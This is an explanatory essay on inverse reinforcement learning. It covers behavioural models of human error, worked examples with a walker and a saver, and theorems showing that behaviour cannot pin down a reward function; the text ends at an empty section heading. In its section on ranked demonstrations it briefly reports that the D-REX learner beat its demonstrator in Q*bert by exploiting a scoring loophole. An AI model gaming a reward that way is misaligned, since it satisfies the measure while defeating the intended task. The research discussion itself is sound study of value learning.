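# Can a utility function be learned from human behaviour and then optimised? Inverse reinforcement learning, systematic bias and the impossibility results

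## Inferring a reward function from behaviour: the idea and its parts

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what an agent wants from what it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL the researcher has the behaviour and looks for the reward function. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) formally introduced the problem to machine learning, though control theorists had known a version of it since Rudolf Kálmán's work in 1964.

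The practical motive for IRL is that good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, borrow the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. Most adults can demonstrate either task, but hardly anyone could write a formula for doing it well. Arora and Doshi (2018) describe IRL as a way to avoid specifying the reward manually. A larger hope is that a machine could learn from behaviour what people want in general, then pursue it over long periods and more competently than they do. Whether IRL can achieve this depends on what goes into the inference.

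### States, actions, rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R and a discount factor γ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π specifies the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action.

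The discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies a reward. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. (Economists write β for this number, which in machine learning usually stands for something else.) Adding up the discounted rewards along one history gives its return:

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

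The value of a policy is its average return. A utility function is more general, because it can rank whole histories or outcomes by any standard. Every reward function induces a utility function through the return, but not every utility function can be induced this way. Skalse and Abate (2024) point to natural preference structures that no reward function can express in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

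One more quantity does most of the work in what follows. Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible ever after. It satisfies a recursion, the Bellman equation, where s′ is the next state and E the average over where the agent may land:

Q⋆(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ maxₐ′ Q⋆(s′, a′) ]

### Three models of how wants become acts

Each person has a planner, p, which maps a reward function R to their behaviour π, including their slips and habits, so that p(R) = π. Nobody has access to p, so an IRL algorithm uses a behavioural model, which is an assumption about what p is, and looks for a reward function from which this model would produce the observed behaviour. Skalse and Abate observe that nearly all IRL algorithms in use rely on one of three such models.

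The oldest is optimality: in every state the person takes only actions with the highest Q⋆. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* begins by characterising all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. When reward depends only on the state, the condition is a list of linear inequalities. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under the person's policy, Pₐ the matrix under some other action a, I the identity matrix, and R the rewards written as a column. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every a, the vector

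(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R

has no negative entry. The second factor, multiplied by R, gives the long-run value of each state, and the first compares where the person's own choice leads with where the alternative would have led.

Real people do not choose the best action every time, and the optimality model can make no sense of someone who does the worse thing on one day in five. Boltzmann rationality allows for this by making better actions exponentially more likely:

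π(a|s) = exp(βQ⋆(s, a)) / Σₐ′ exp(βQ⋆(s, a′))

The coefficient β measures how reliably the person chooses well. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, and as β grows the policy approaches the optimal one. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) use this model to combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions, whereas earlier methods picked out a single function.

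The third model, maximum causal entropy, changes the objective itself. The person maximises discounted reward plus a bonus for keeping their behaviour random, αH(π(s)) at each step, where H is Shannon entropy (−Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s), largest when all actions are equally likely) and α sets the size of the bonus. The policy that does best by this standard follows from a "soft" Bellman equation, in which a smoothed maximum replaces the ordinary one:

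Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], with V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a)/α) / Σₐ′ exp(Q(s, a′)/α)

The last line looks like the Boltzmann formula, with 1/α in place of β, but Q is defined differently. A Boltzmann-rational person may err now but values each option as if they will never err again. Under maximum causal entropy, the value of the present choice takes into account the noise in later ones. Skalse and Abate defend this as a model of limited rationality with the example of two train routes, one direct and the other slightly faster if the traveller makes every connection. A perfect planner might take the faster route, but someone who knows their plans are fallible may well prefer the direct one.

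### A small case, forwards and backwards

Suppose a walker comes to a fork. The left path leads to a bench, where the walk ends with a reward of 1. The right path gives no reward on the first step and leads to a second fork, where both branches end at the same lake, with a reward of 2. Let γ = 0.9 and β = α = 1.

In the forward direction, from reward to policy, the left turn has a Q⋆ of 1 and the right turn has a Q⋆ of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An optimal walker always turns right. A Boltzmann-rational walker does so with probability e^1.8 / (e^1.8 + e^1), or 69%. For the maximum-entropy walker, the second fork has a soft value of log(e² + e²) ≈ 2.69, which is more than the lake is worth, because two equally good branches leave room for randomness. The right turn then has a soft Q of about 2.42, and the walker takes it 81% of the time.

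Now reverse the problem. An observer has watched the walker on a great many mornings and counted 69% right turns. The observer knows the numbers for the bench, for γ and for β, and wants the worth r of the lake. Dividing one Boltzmann probability by another and taking logarithms gives

log(0.69/0.31) = β(Q⋆(right) − Q⋆(left)), that is, 0.8 = 0.9r − 1,

and so r = 2, which is correct. The other two models lead to other answers from the same count.

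| Behavioural model | Right turns if the lake is worth 2 | Worth of the lake inferred from 69% right turns |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | 100% | 1.11 |
| Boltzmann rationality | 69% | 2.00 |
| Maximum causal entropy | 81% | 1.31 |

The figure for optimality is the value at which the two paths tie, because an optimal walker would mix them only in that case. If the walker had turned right every morning, the observer could have inferred from the optimality model only that the lake is worth at least 1.11. Without the bench as a known reference point, even the Boltzmann calculation could not give a single value for the lake, because it would have one equation and two unknowns. This is a first sign that the same behaviour may fit many reward functions.

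The maximum-entropy procedure that Rawat and Rust describe treats the reward as a weighted sum of features of each action, such as minutes of travel or metres of climb. The algorithm guesses the weights and solves the soft Bellman equation backwards to obtain a policy. It then runs that policy forwards, totals each feature along the way, and compares the totals with the human demonstrator's. It adjusts each weight in proportion to the difference in that feature's totals and repeats the cycle until the totals agree.

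### The same inversion in other fields

Economists have long worked with revealed preference, the principle that a buyer who chooses one of two available things shows a preference for it. In econometrics, dynamic discrete choice extends this principle to sequences of decisions, and its standard assumptions give exactly the same formulas as maximum causal entropy. Rawat and Rust stress that the interpretation differs. In the econometric model, the subject always takes the best action and only looks erratic because the subject can see part of the reward that the observer can't. Cognitive scientists study inverse planning as an account of how people ordinarily understand one another, in which they infer someone's goal by asking what goal would make the person's action a sensible plan.

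The same choice frequencies include errors under a Boltzmann model but none under the econometric reading, which treats them as the output of a discrete-choice model. Both models use the same formula, so anyone looking for mistakes in the data cannot tell from the formula alone which model correctly describes the person.

### A route planner and a long-term optimiser

Researchers want inferred rewards for two different purposes. One is to get a bounded task done about as well as the people who demonstrated it. The route model in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes and colleagues, 2023), built from recorded trips, was still the largest published example known to Rawat and Rust in August 2026. Its states are some 200 million road segments, and its actions are the turns between them. The researchers trained a reward function with 360 million parameters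 on 110 million trips, and the routing service then needs only an ordinary graph search to find the path with the highest total reward. A learned reward suits this job better than a learned policy because the reward for a road segment stays the same whatever the destination, whereas a policy must specify a turn at each junction for every possible destination.

Rawat and Rust report the result as a 16–24% improvement in global route quality, but the original figures measure only how often the recommended route exactly matched the one the traveller took. Compared with a hand-tuned baseline, exact matches for driving rose worldwide from 42.8% to 49.6%, a relative gain of 15.9%. The relative gain for mopeds and other two-wheelers was 24.1%, but that figure comes from a small set of trial cities because no worldwide data existed. The overlap between the recommended and actual routes, a more forgiving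 measure, rose from 69.1% to 72.1% for driving worldwide. These are respectable gains at that scale, but both measures score agreement with travellers, so neither could show that a recommended route was better than the one the traveller chose.

The same experiment also compares behavioural models on human data. The algorithm has a setting for the number of steps over which the modelled driver chooses noisily before following the single best route to the end. With zero steps, it reduces to a method similar in spirit to the optimality model; with one step, to Boltzmann rationality; and with no limit, to maximum entropy. In the trial cities, with the richest reward function, these versions reached 46.8%, 49.9% and 50.1% exact matches for driving, respectively. Ten steps did best, at 50.3%. Barnes and colleagues suspect that drivers weigh the alternatives close at hand and approximate the rest.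 The three noisy versions lie within half a percentage point of one another, so allowing for noise improved route prediction, but the kind of noise made little difference.

The learned rewards also did not have to match drivers' actual preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that nobody ever closes. Drivers used the road anyway, so training gave the gated segment a large positive reward, which offset the error in the map. Barnes and colleagues concede that their model will learn some rewards that do not reflect what users prefer. For a route planner, this does little harm as long as the routes are right.

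This tolerance has a theoretical counterpart. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm attains performance close to the expert's, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, two policies that accumulate the same feature totals earn the same reward under any weights, so a learner that matches the expert's totals also matches the expert's performance without knowing the weights.

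The other purpose is to supply the objective for a system that acts over the long term, in circumstances its demonstrators never faced, and is supposed to do better than they would. Writers on AI safety call this ambitious value learning, and they call the bounded kind narrow value learning. Economists already do part of this. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, where taxes on new cars have been very high for so long that past data could not show what a cut would do. The economists inferred car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the old tax and used them to compute what would happen under other taxes. They concluded that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would leave most citizens better off. They used the inferred preferences both to predict choices in a new environment and to judge whether the outcome would be good, although people remain free to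 reject the advice.

A more ambitious system would leave that judgement to the optimiser, and Abbeel and Ng's guarantee does not cover this case. A system that matches the expert's totals also matches the expert's errors. To do better, it has to depart from what it saw people do, and it can only use the inferred reward to identify which departures are improvements. That requires some account of which human acts were mistakes. Skalse and Abate make the same distinction: when the aim is imitation, the inferred preferences need not correspond to the demonstrator's real intentions so long as they help, but when the aim is to learn what someone wants, they have to capture those intentions as faithfully as possible. A spurious reward on a gate in Nottingham does no harm in a route planner, but it would give a system free to choose its own destinations a reason to go there.

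## Why doing better than people requires a model of their mistakes

To do better than the people it learned from, a system has to know which of their acts were mistakes. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the problem of working out what a person wants is still wide open, even if we assume unlimited data and computing power. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, he imagines having a complete lookup table of what one person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find in this table any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes the difficulties of gathering data and limited computing time.

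In a later comment, Christiano explains that by "goal inference" he meant value learning. He adds that he assumed the aim was to do much better than humans, and his argument depends on that aim.

### The argument

The lookup table is the person's policy π. A learner that has it exactly can run it, turning left wherever the person would turn left. Christiano's first premise is that making a model of behaviour more accurate can only make it a more faithful copy of the person, including their mistakes.

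His second premise is that improving on π means departing from it somewhere, so the learner needs a reason to depart in one place and not another. In IRL, the behavioural model provides that reason. In the earlier example, an observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality treats the walker's left turns as slips and recommends turning right every day. If they were slips, this raises the average value of the walk from 1.55 to 1.8. If the walker just likes variety, the advice makes the walks worse. Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because it determines which parts of the person's behaviour the system should keep and which it should discard.

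The third premise is that predictive accuracy cannot pick out the right error model. Researchers normally prefer whichever model predicts new data better. But two behavioural models, each paired with a suitable reward function, can predict exactly the same policy, and then no test on behaviour favours either. (A theorem from 2018 shows that no quantity of behavioural data fixes the split between values and errors.)

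Christiano doubts that writing the error model by hand would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour, because people are not rational agents with some noise added. He also accepts that progress in cognitive science may show the question to be ill-defined.

### One savings rate, three recommendations

Suppose someone saves 5% of their income. Divide their life into working years and a later period in which they live on their savings. If they save a share s, and their satisfaction in each period grows with the logarithm of what they spend, their utility is

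U(s) = log(1 − s) + w log s

plus a constant that depends on income and interest. The weight w combines how much they care about the later period with how likely they are to reach it. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best savings rate, s = w/(1 + w). Someone who acts as if w were 1/19, or about 0.053, saves exactly 5%.

Here are three accounts of this person's errors. In the first, they make none. In the second, they are impatient, and when it is time to save they give the later period only half the weight they would give it on reflection. In the third, they are too cautious and believe they are twice as likely to reach the later period as they really are.

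| Error model | True w | Predicted savings rate | Recommended savings rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.053 | 5% | 5% |
| Impatience | 0.105 | 5% | 9.5% |
| Excessive caution | 0.026 | 5% | 2.6% |

All three predict 5% at every level of income and every rate of interest, so even decades of bank statements would not show which is correct. A system that wrongly concluded that a person was too cautious would halve their savings when it should nearly double them.

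Other entries in the lookup table might help. An impatient saver who knows their own weakness may pay to have money locked away until retirement, which the other two accounts give no reason to expect. But the observer again needs a view about errors to decide whether this purchase expresses the saver's considered view or is a mistake, perhaps made under pressure from a salesman.

### How well models now predict human choices

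Christiano expected ordinary progress in AI to bring fairly good predictions of human behaviour, and he cared about the problem that would remain. AI can now do much of that prediction. The best-known example is Centaur, a language model that Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned on 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychological experiments. The final version of their paper, *Centaur*, appeared in Nature as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025).

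Researchers in this field usually score models by negative log-likelihood, the average of −log q, where q is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made. Lower is better. On participants held out of the training data, Centaur scored 0.44, against 0.58 for the same language model before fine-tuning and 0.56 for specialised cognitive models. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of roughly 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment, and it kept its lead when the researchers changed the story around a task or added a third option to a two-way choice.

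There may not be much left to gain on tasks of this kind. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and found that models with 0.6 to 1 billion parameters could match Centaur, which has 70 billion, on new participants. Eight of their models, of very different sizes, scored between 0.509 and 0.537, which suggests they were close to a limit. One explanation is that the remaining variation is noise in people's choices, though Oh and Gobet accept that the training method could be setting the limit. On eighteen experiments from outside the training data, the same eight models ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, with no sign of a shared limit.

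Predicting a particular individual is harder. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) report that their model Chiron predicted people's withheld answers and choices with an average accuracy of 0.504 across 29 domains, compared with 0.393 to 0.418 for leading general-purpose models. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each complete several tasks, and trained a model to predict a person's choices in one task from their behaviour in another. Its negative log-likelihood was 0.04 to 0.08 lower than Centaur's, a real but modest gain. These results fall far short of a complete lookup table, and most of them concern short, artificial tasks.

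These models do not distinguish mistakes from other choices. In one of the experiments used to test Centaur, some people repeat whatever was just rewarded while others reason about how the game works. Centaur reproduced both habits and the mixtures in between, but nothing in its training identified either habit as an error. Oh and Gobet say that such models explain nothing about how people choose. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of "behavior sans cognition".

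There is also some evidence that training a model to do better than people can make it worse at predicting them. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants. Base models, which have learned only to predict text, got better at predicting people with each generation. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into a useful assistant, made them worse at it, and this effect has grown. In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction-tuning rose from 0.02 to 0.16 standard deviations over four generations. The effect was among the largest in reasoning tasks, where Binz and colleagues suggest that training for correct answers overwrites the human biases that base models had learned.

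If that is right, the improvement came from a standard of correctness that the developers supplied and that human behaviour did not contain. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the effects are small and the gap was just as prominent in psycholinguistics, where correcting errors is a less obvious explanation. Further training also does not always have this result. Fine-tuning Centaur on human choices made it better at predicting people, even in new tasks.

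### Narrow domains

Christiano grants that simple error models have been good enough so far. In a narrow enough domain, people behave more or less rationally, and an assumption such as "mistakes are random" is roughly true. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, because the consequences of those decisions extend beyond a simple domain. The Google Maps route planner is one of the narrow cases. His argument therefore applies only to ambitious uses, which are the ones at issue here.

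### Learning from ranked demonstrations

A more direct challenge comes from learners that have beaten their demonstrators. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, introduced T-REX, an algorithm that starts from a set of poor demonstrations ranked from worst to best. It trains a neural network to assign rewards to states so that a better-ranked demonstration gets a higher total. If Rᵢ and Rⱼ are the totals for two demonstrations, the model puts the probability that j is the better one at

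exp(Rⱼ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the ranking. An ordinary reinforcement learner then maximises the learned reward.

The researchers tried this on eight Atari games, with twelve demonstrations per game from partly trained game-playing programs. They hid the on-screen score from the network. T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven games. It scored 221 in Breakout, where the best demonstration had scored 32, but it scored 0 in Hero, where the best demonstration had scored 13,235. When it learned from recordings of human novices, it beat the best of them in three out of five games.

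The ranking supplies a judgement about which behaviour is better, which Christiano argues behaviour alone cannot provide. In the main experiments, the ranking came from the true game score. When online workers ranked the demonstrations instead, the researchers first told them the goal of the game. The workers' rankings agreed with the true scores on only 63% to 88% of pairs, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. The method therefore still needs someone to judge which demonstrations are better, though those judgements can be quite noisy.

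A follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, explains why rankings are so informative. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes any single demonstration look optimal, but it cannot explain why one demonstration ranks above another. If comparisons fell at random, each would on average halve the range of candidate reward functions, so that about seven would eliminate 99% of it. (Comparisons do not fall at random in practice.) The paper also proves a sufficient condition for beating the demonstrator. Let J be value by the true reward function, and ε the largest error of the learned reward in any state. Improvement is certain if

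J(optimal) − J(demonstrator) > δ + 2ε/(1 − γ)

where δ measures how far the learned policy's feature totals are from those of the optimal policy. Leaving δ aside, the demonstrator's average shortfall per step has to be more than twice the worst error in the learned reward. The better the demonstrator, then, the more accurate the reward must be, including in states that no demonstration ever reached.

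The same paper's algorithm, D-REX, ranks behaviour without asking anyone to judge the results. It copies the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the copy and ranks the less noisy versions higher. This relies on the assumption that the demonstrator is trying to maximise the true reward and that random noise makes things worse. D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight tasks out of nine, although in one game, Q\*bert, it did so by exploiting a known loophole that yields almost unlimited points. The assumption is plausible for a video game, but it would not help with the saver. Under all three error models, a steady 5% is better than a rate picked at random, so adding noise produces the same ranking each time and can't show whether to save 2.6% or 9.5%.

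More recent work needs very little outside information. In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) learn from several demonstrators of unknown skill. They model all the demonstrators as mixing the same optimal policy and the same suboptimal policy, but in different proportions. These differences let the algorithm sort actions into two groups without any labels. The method performed well even when only 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's behaviour was optimal. But the data do not determine which group is the good one, because swapping the labels fits equally well, so Pan and colleagues have to ask an expert. A single query can be enough, on the strong assumption that all human behaviour divides into one right way and one wrong way of doing things.

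### More time or more copies

It may also be possible to improve on people without inferring a reward function. The lookup table covers every sequence of observations, so it includes what the person would decide after a year of study, or after reading the notes of a hundred copies of themselves who had worked on the same question. A system that acted on those entries would still be imitating the person, but it could do much better than the person ordinarily does. This is a gap in the argument if we take the premise about imitation to mean that an imitator can never do better than the person it imitates.

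How much it achieves depends on the kind of error. If 25 independent copies of the Boltzmann-rational walker voted each morning, the majority would choose the right-hand path about 98% of the time, compared with 69% for one walker. A vote among 25 copies of the impatient saver would settle on 5%. Extra time might cure the saver's impatience or only help them rationalise it, so trusting the outcome means assuming that reflection corrects more errors than it adds.

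The proposal also relies on prediction where present models are weakest. Nobody has data on a person's conclusions after a century of thought, and Oh and Gobet's models did much worse on unfamiliar experiments than on familiar ones. A simulated deliberation would also have to run on its own output for a long time. Binz and colleagues reported human-like behaviour when they ran Centaur this way on three tasks, but *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) disputes this. In its tests, Centaur predicted people's next choices well, but when it generated its own choices, it sometimes failed to adapt at all after the rewards switched from one option to the other.

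## Reward functions that behaviour cannot tell apart even with a correct model

Even a correct model of how a person's wants lead to actions, including mistakes, is not enough to work out their reward function from their behaviour. This remains true if an observer also knows the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the exact frequency of every choice. Many reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, and some of them would lead an optimiser to pursue quite different things.

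### What choice frequencies reveal

The earlier calculation of the lake's worth compared two choice probabilities under Boltzmann rationality. Its counterpart under maximum causal entropy is

α log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)

Rawat and Rust point out that behaviour reveals only the differences in value between the actions available in a state. If every action in a state became more valuable by the same amount, nobody would choose differently. A walker's choices at a fork show how much better the right turn is than the left, but not how good it is to be at the fork.

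Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that behaviour supplies too few numbers to determine the rewards. With n states and k actions in each, there are nk unknown rewards. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, which is n too few, one for each state. More data would make the estimates of these numbers more precise but would not add new ones.

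The missing numbers are the values of the states, V(s). Write P(s′|s, a) for the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Rearranging the soft Bellman equation gives

R(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)V(s′)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. Cao and colleagues prove that any function V will do. Each choice of V gives exactly one reward function that produces the observed policy, and V is then the value function that goes with it. It follows that if R is the true reward function, the others that fit are exactly those of the form

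R_h(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a)h(s′) − h(s)

where h assigns any number to each state. Researchers call this potential shaping, and h the potential. It works like a loan. On entering a state the person receives a payment of γh(s′), and one step later they pay back h(s′), which discounting has reduced to the same amount. Over a whole history everything cancels except −h at the starting state, and no action can change that.

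### The lake or the right turn

Take a simpler version of the walk, with three states: a fork, a bench and a lake. The left path leads to the bench and the right path to the lake. The walker collects a reward of 1 at the bench or 2 at the lake, and the walk ends there. Turning has no reward of its own. With γ = 0.9 and α = 1, the right turn is better by 0.9 × 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the walker takes it 71% of the time. (Boltzmann rationality with β = 1 gives the same figure, because the walker makes only one choice.)

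The council now reroutes the paths so that the left one leads to the lake and the right one to the bench. The table compares the true reward function with two others from the same family.

| What the walker likes | Turning left | Turning right | Bench | Lake | Right turns before | Right turns after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lake (true) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 71% | 29% |
| The lake, and turning right | 0 | 0.45 | 1 | 1.5 | 71% | 50% |
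| Only the turns themselves | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 71% | 71% |

The second row comes from setting h to 0.5 at the lake, and the third from setting it to 1 at the bench and 2 at the lake. Before the change, no observation of this walker could distinguish the rows. After it, a system that optimised the third row would turn right every morning and take someone who loves lakes to the bench.

The reason is that the formula for R_h contains P, the old transition probabilities, so part of the reward for an action depends on where that action used to lead. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique. People's decision rules change when their circumstances do, so a rule that fits past behaviour may not predict behaviour under a new policy.

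### A reward function that fits any behaviour

Setting V to zero everywhere gives the simplest member of the family, R(s, a) = α log π(a|s). This reward is the logarithm of how often the person takes each action in each state, scaled by α, and it fits their behaviour perfectly. The soft value of every state is α log Σ π(a|s) = α log 1 = 0, so future states don't affect the choice, and the softmax of the rewards gives back the original probabilities. In the walk, the reward is −1.24 for turning left, −0.34 for turning right and 0 at both destinations.

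This describes a person who does everything for its own sake and never plans. It also fits any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability, so a perfect fit in a single environment is no evidence that the model of the person is right, let alone the reward function. Cao and colleagues note that many IRL methods tacitly assume the demonstrator is short-sighted in this way.

### The other standard models

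Skalse and Abate characterise the ambiguity for each of the three standard models. Under Boltzmann rationality it has the same form as under maximum causal entropy. The choice probabilities determine how far each action falls short of the best one in its state, but they do not determine the values of the states. The log π trick also has an equivalent here, which is to take log π(a|s), subtract its value for the most common action in that state, and divide by β.

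If the person is perfectly optimal, many more reward functions fit their behaviour, as with the walker who turned right every morning. Whatever policy the person follows, it is optimal under a reward of 1 for what they do and 0 for everything else. Someone who makes mistakes at a known rate therefore reveals more about what they want than someone who never makes any, because the frequency of the mistakes shows how much they would lose by making them.

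Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the state in which the person arrives, and show that this reveals structure earlier analyses missed. If the potential term follows the actual destination, as γh(s′) − h(s), the added terms cancel under any transition probabilities, so including them doesn't change which policy is best, even after the paths change. But behaviour determines only the average reward of an action over the destinations it had at the time. Before the rerouting, turning right could not take the walker to the bench, so a reward function that fits the data can assign any value to that event.

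### Fixing one reward in each state

The observer is short by one number per state, so one known reward per state would make up the difference. Econometricians often supply it through an anchor action a₀ whose reward they claim to know, such as doing nothing. This gives n linear equations for the n values:

V(s) = R(s, a₀) − α log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a₀)V(s′)

Once these are solved, every other reward follows. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study of serial fiction that uses the reader's option to stop as the anchor and sets its reward to zero. This let the researchers separate enjoyment of the present episode from hope for a better one later, which they needed to do to predict the effects of making some episodes free.

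If the anchor is wrong, the data will not reveal it. Suppose an observer of the walk correctly assumes 0 for turning left and 1 for the bench, but wrongly assumes 1 for the lake. They will conclude that turning right is worth 0.9 in itself. This fits the walker's past behaviour perfectly but predicts 71% right turns after the rerouting, when the true figure is 29%. Stopping a story may well be worth about the same to a reader at any point. It is harder to believe that doing nothing always has about the same value, since an hour of it is worse for someone in pain than for someone in good health.

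*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) relaxes the requirement to fix the reward for one action. The observer instead fixes a weighted average over actions, Σ μ(a|s)R(s, a) = g(s), and chooses both the weights μ and the values of g. An ordinary classifier estimates the policy π, and a regression method then solves a linear Bellman equation for the remaining unknowns. The values of g can come from measured outcomes, such as records of how patients fared under standard care. But those records can fix the reward only if somebody has already decided that the recorded outcome is what matters.

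Another restriction lets the reward depend only on the state and never on the action. In the walk, this is enough to show that the lake is worth exactly 1 more than the bench, because the two turns can no longer have different rewards of their own. Cao and colleagues show that with deterministic transitions this restriction identifies the reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of alternatives links all the states, where two states are alternatives if some third state can lead to either. Rawat and Rust describe a 2018 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated four-legged ant and then disabled two of its legs. The ant failed completely with a purely imitative method, but developed a new, crawling gait with a method that separates the reward from the potential term. Applied to people, the restriction assumes that they don't care how they bring about a result, for example by lying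 or by telling the truth, unless the state records how they did it.

### Watching the same wants in different circumstances

The rerouting that exposed the wrong reward functions could also have ruled them out. If an observer sees the walker turn right 71% of the time before the change and 29% afterwards, the observer can subtract one equation from the other and conclude that the lake is worth 1 more than the bench and that neither turn is better in itself. The observer still doesn't know the overall level of the rewards at the fork and at the destinations, but no choice in this walk depends on it.

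Cao and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose two agents share a reward function and the observer sees each one's policy, but they have different transition probabilities, P and P̃, or different discount factors, γ and γ̃. The shared reward is identified up to a constant if the equation

w(s) − γ Σ P(s′|s, a)w(s′) = w̃(s) − γ̃ Σ P̃(s′|s, a)w̃(s′)

can hold for all states and actions only when w or w̃ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the failure case in terms of potentials. If one potential in the first environment and another in the second turn the true reward into the same wrong one, the wrong one fits both sets of behaviour.

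Checking this for every possible w is awkward. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give an equivalent test that a computer can run. For each action, they write the matrices I − γPₐ and I − γ̃P̃ₐ side by side, then stack the results for all the actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the stacked matrix has rank 2n − 1.

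A pair of environments can pass this test and still be useless in practice. Suppose that, instead of rerouting the paths permanently, the council swaps them at random on one morning in fifty, after the walker has chosen. Right turns fall from 71.1% to 70.4%. In theory the two frequencies identify the reward, but an error of less than one percentage point in either would double the lake's apparent advantage or erase it. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence would take about 30,000 mornings, or eighty years, under each arrangement. Cao and colleagues therefore warn that the equations need to be well conditioned, meaning that small errors in the estimated probabilities do not cause large errors in the reward.

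Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of agents or environments is enough to identify the reward if a variable is exogenous, meaning that its future depends only on its own past and not on anything the agent does. The weather is an example, and so are stock prices for a small investor. If someone enjoys sunshine for its own sake, a sunny day adds the same amount to the value of every option they have, so they choose as they would if they did not care about the weather. This does no harm as long as the variable stays outside everyone's control. It would matter for a system that could influence the climate or the stock market, because the behaviour of people who could not influence either may contain no information about what climate or stock prices they want.

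### Different horizons and designed experiments

Comparing agents who differ only in patience can help distinguish reward functions, just as comparing behaviour in different environments can. A walker who loves the lake but has a discount factor of 0.5 turns right 62% of the time, since the lake's advantage shrinks with delay. A walker with the same discount factor who likes turning right for its own sake still does so 71% of the time. However, researchers must know both agents' discount factors to use this method, and they seldom do.

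Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, tried to infer agents' discount factors along with the reward. They built three small simulated domains, including one in which agents weigh the risk of falling off a cliff against a large reward, and searched a grid of discount factors in steps of 0.01. With three agents, only the true discount factors were compatible with any reward function. With two agents in the simplest domain, every pair they tried was compatible with some reward function, and about 40% of those reward functions did badly on new tasks. Yao and colleagues did not prove that different horizons identify both the reward and the discount factors in general, and they list the conditions for this as future work, although Rawat and Rust summarise the paper as showing it. They also assume that all the agents want the same things,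 which a simulation can guarantee, but patient and impatient people may well want different things.

An experimenter who can choose the agent's environments may need only a few to identify its reward function. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) consider an optimal agent whose reward depends only on the state. They set aside differences that no experiment could reveal because they never affect the agent's behaviour, such as adding a constant to every reward or measuring in cents instead of dollars. They show that if the experimenter can impose any transition probabilities on a fixed set of states, the remaining ambiguity can be removed in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically with the precision required. As with ranked demonstrations, the method is repeated halving. The experimenter offers the agent a choice between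 staying in some state and a gamble between the best state and the worst, then adjusts the odds according to the answer. After ten rounds, the value of that state is known to within a thousandth of the range between worst and best.

Amin and Singh's examples are a psychologist who rearranges a mouse's maze and an engineer who sends a driver over several terrains. They also consider the case where only certain environments are available, in which choosing each next experiment greedily is close to the best possible. But to learn how someone weighs their career against their children, an experimenter would have to vary what each choice leads to, and for the most important choices that is usually impossible or wrong.

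### What survives the ambiguity

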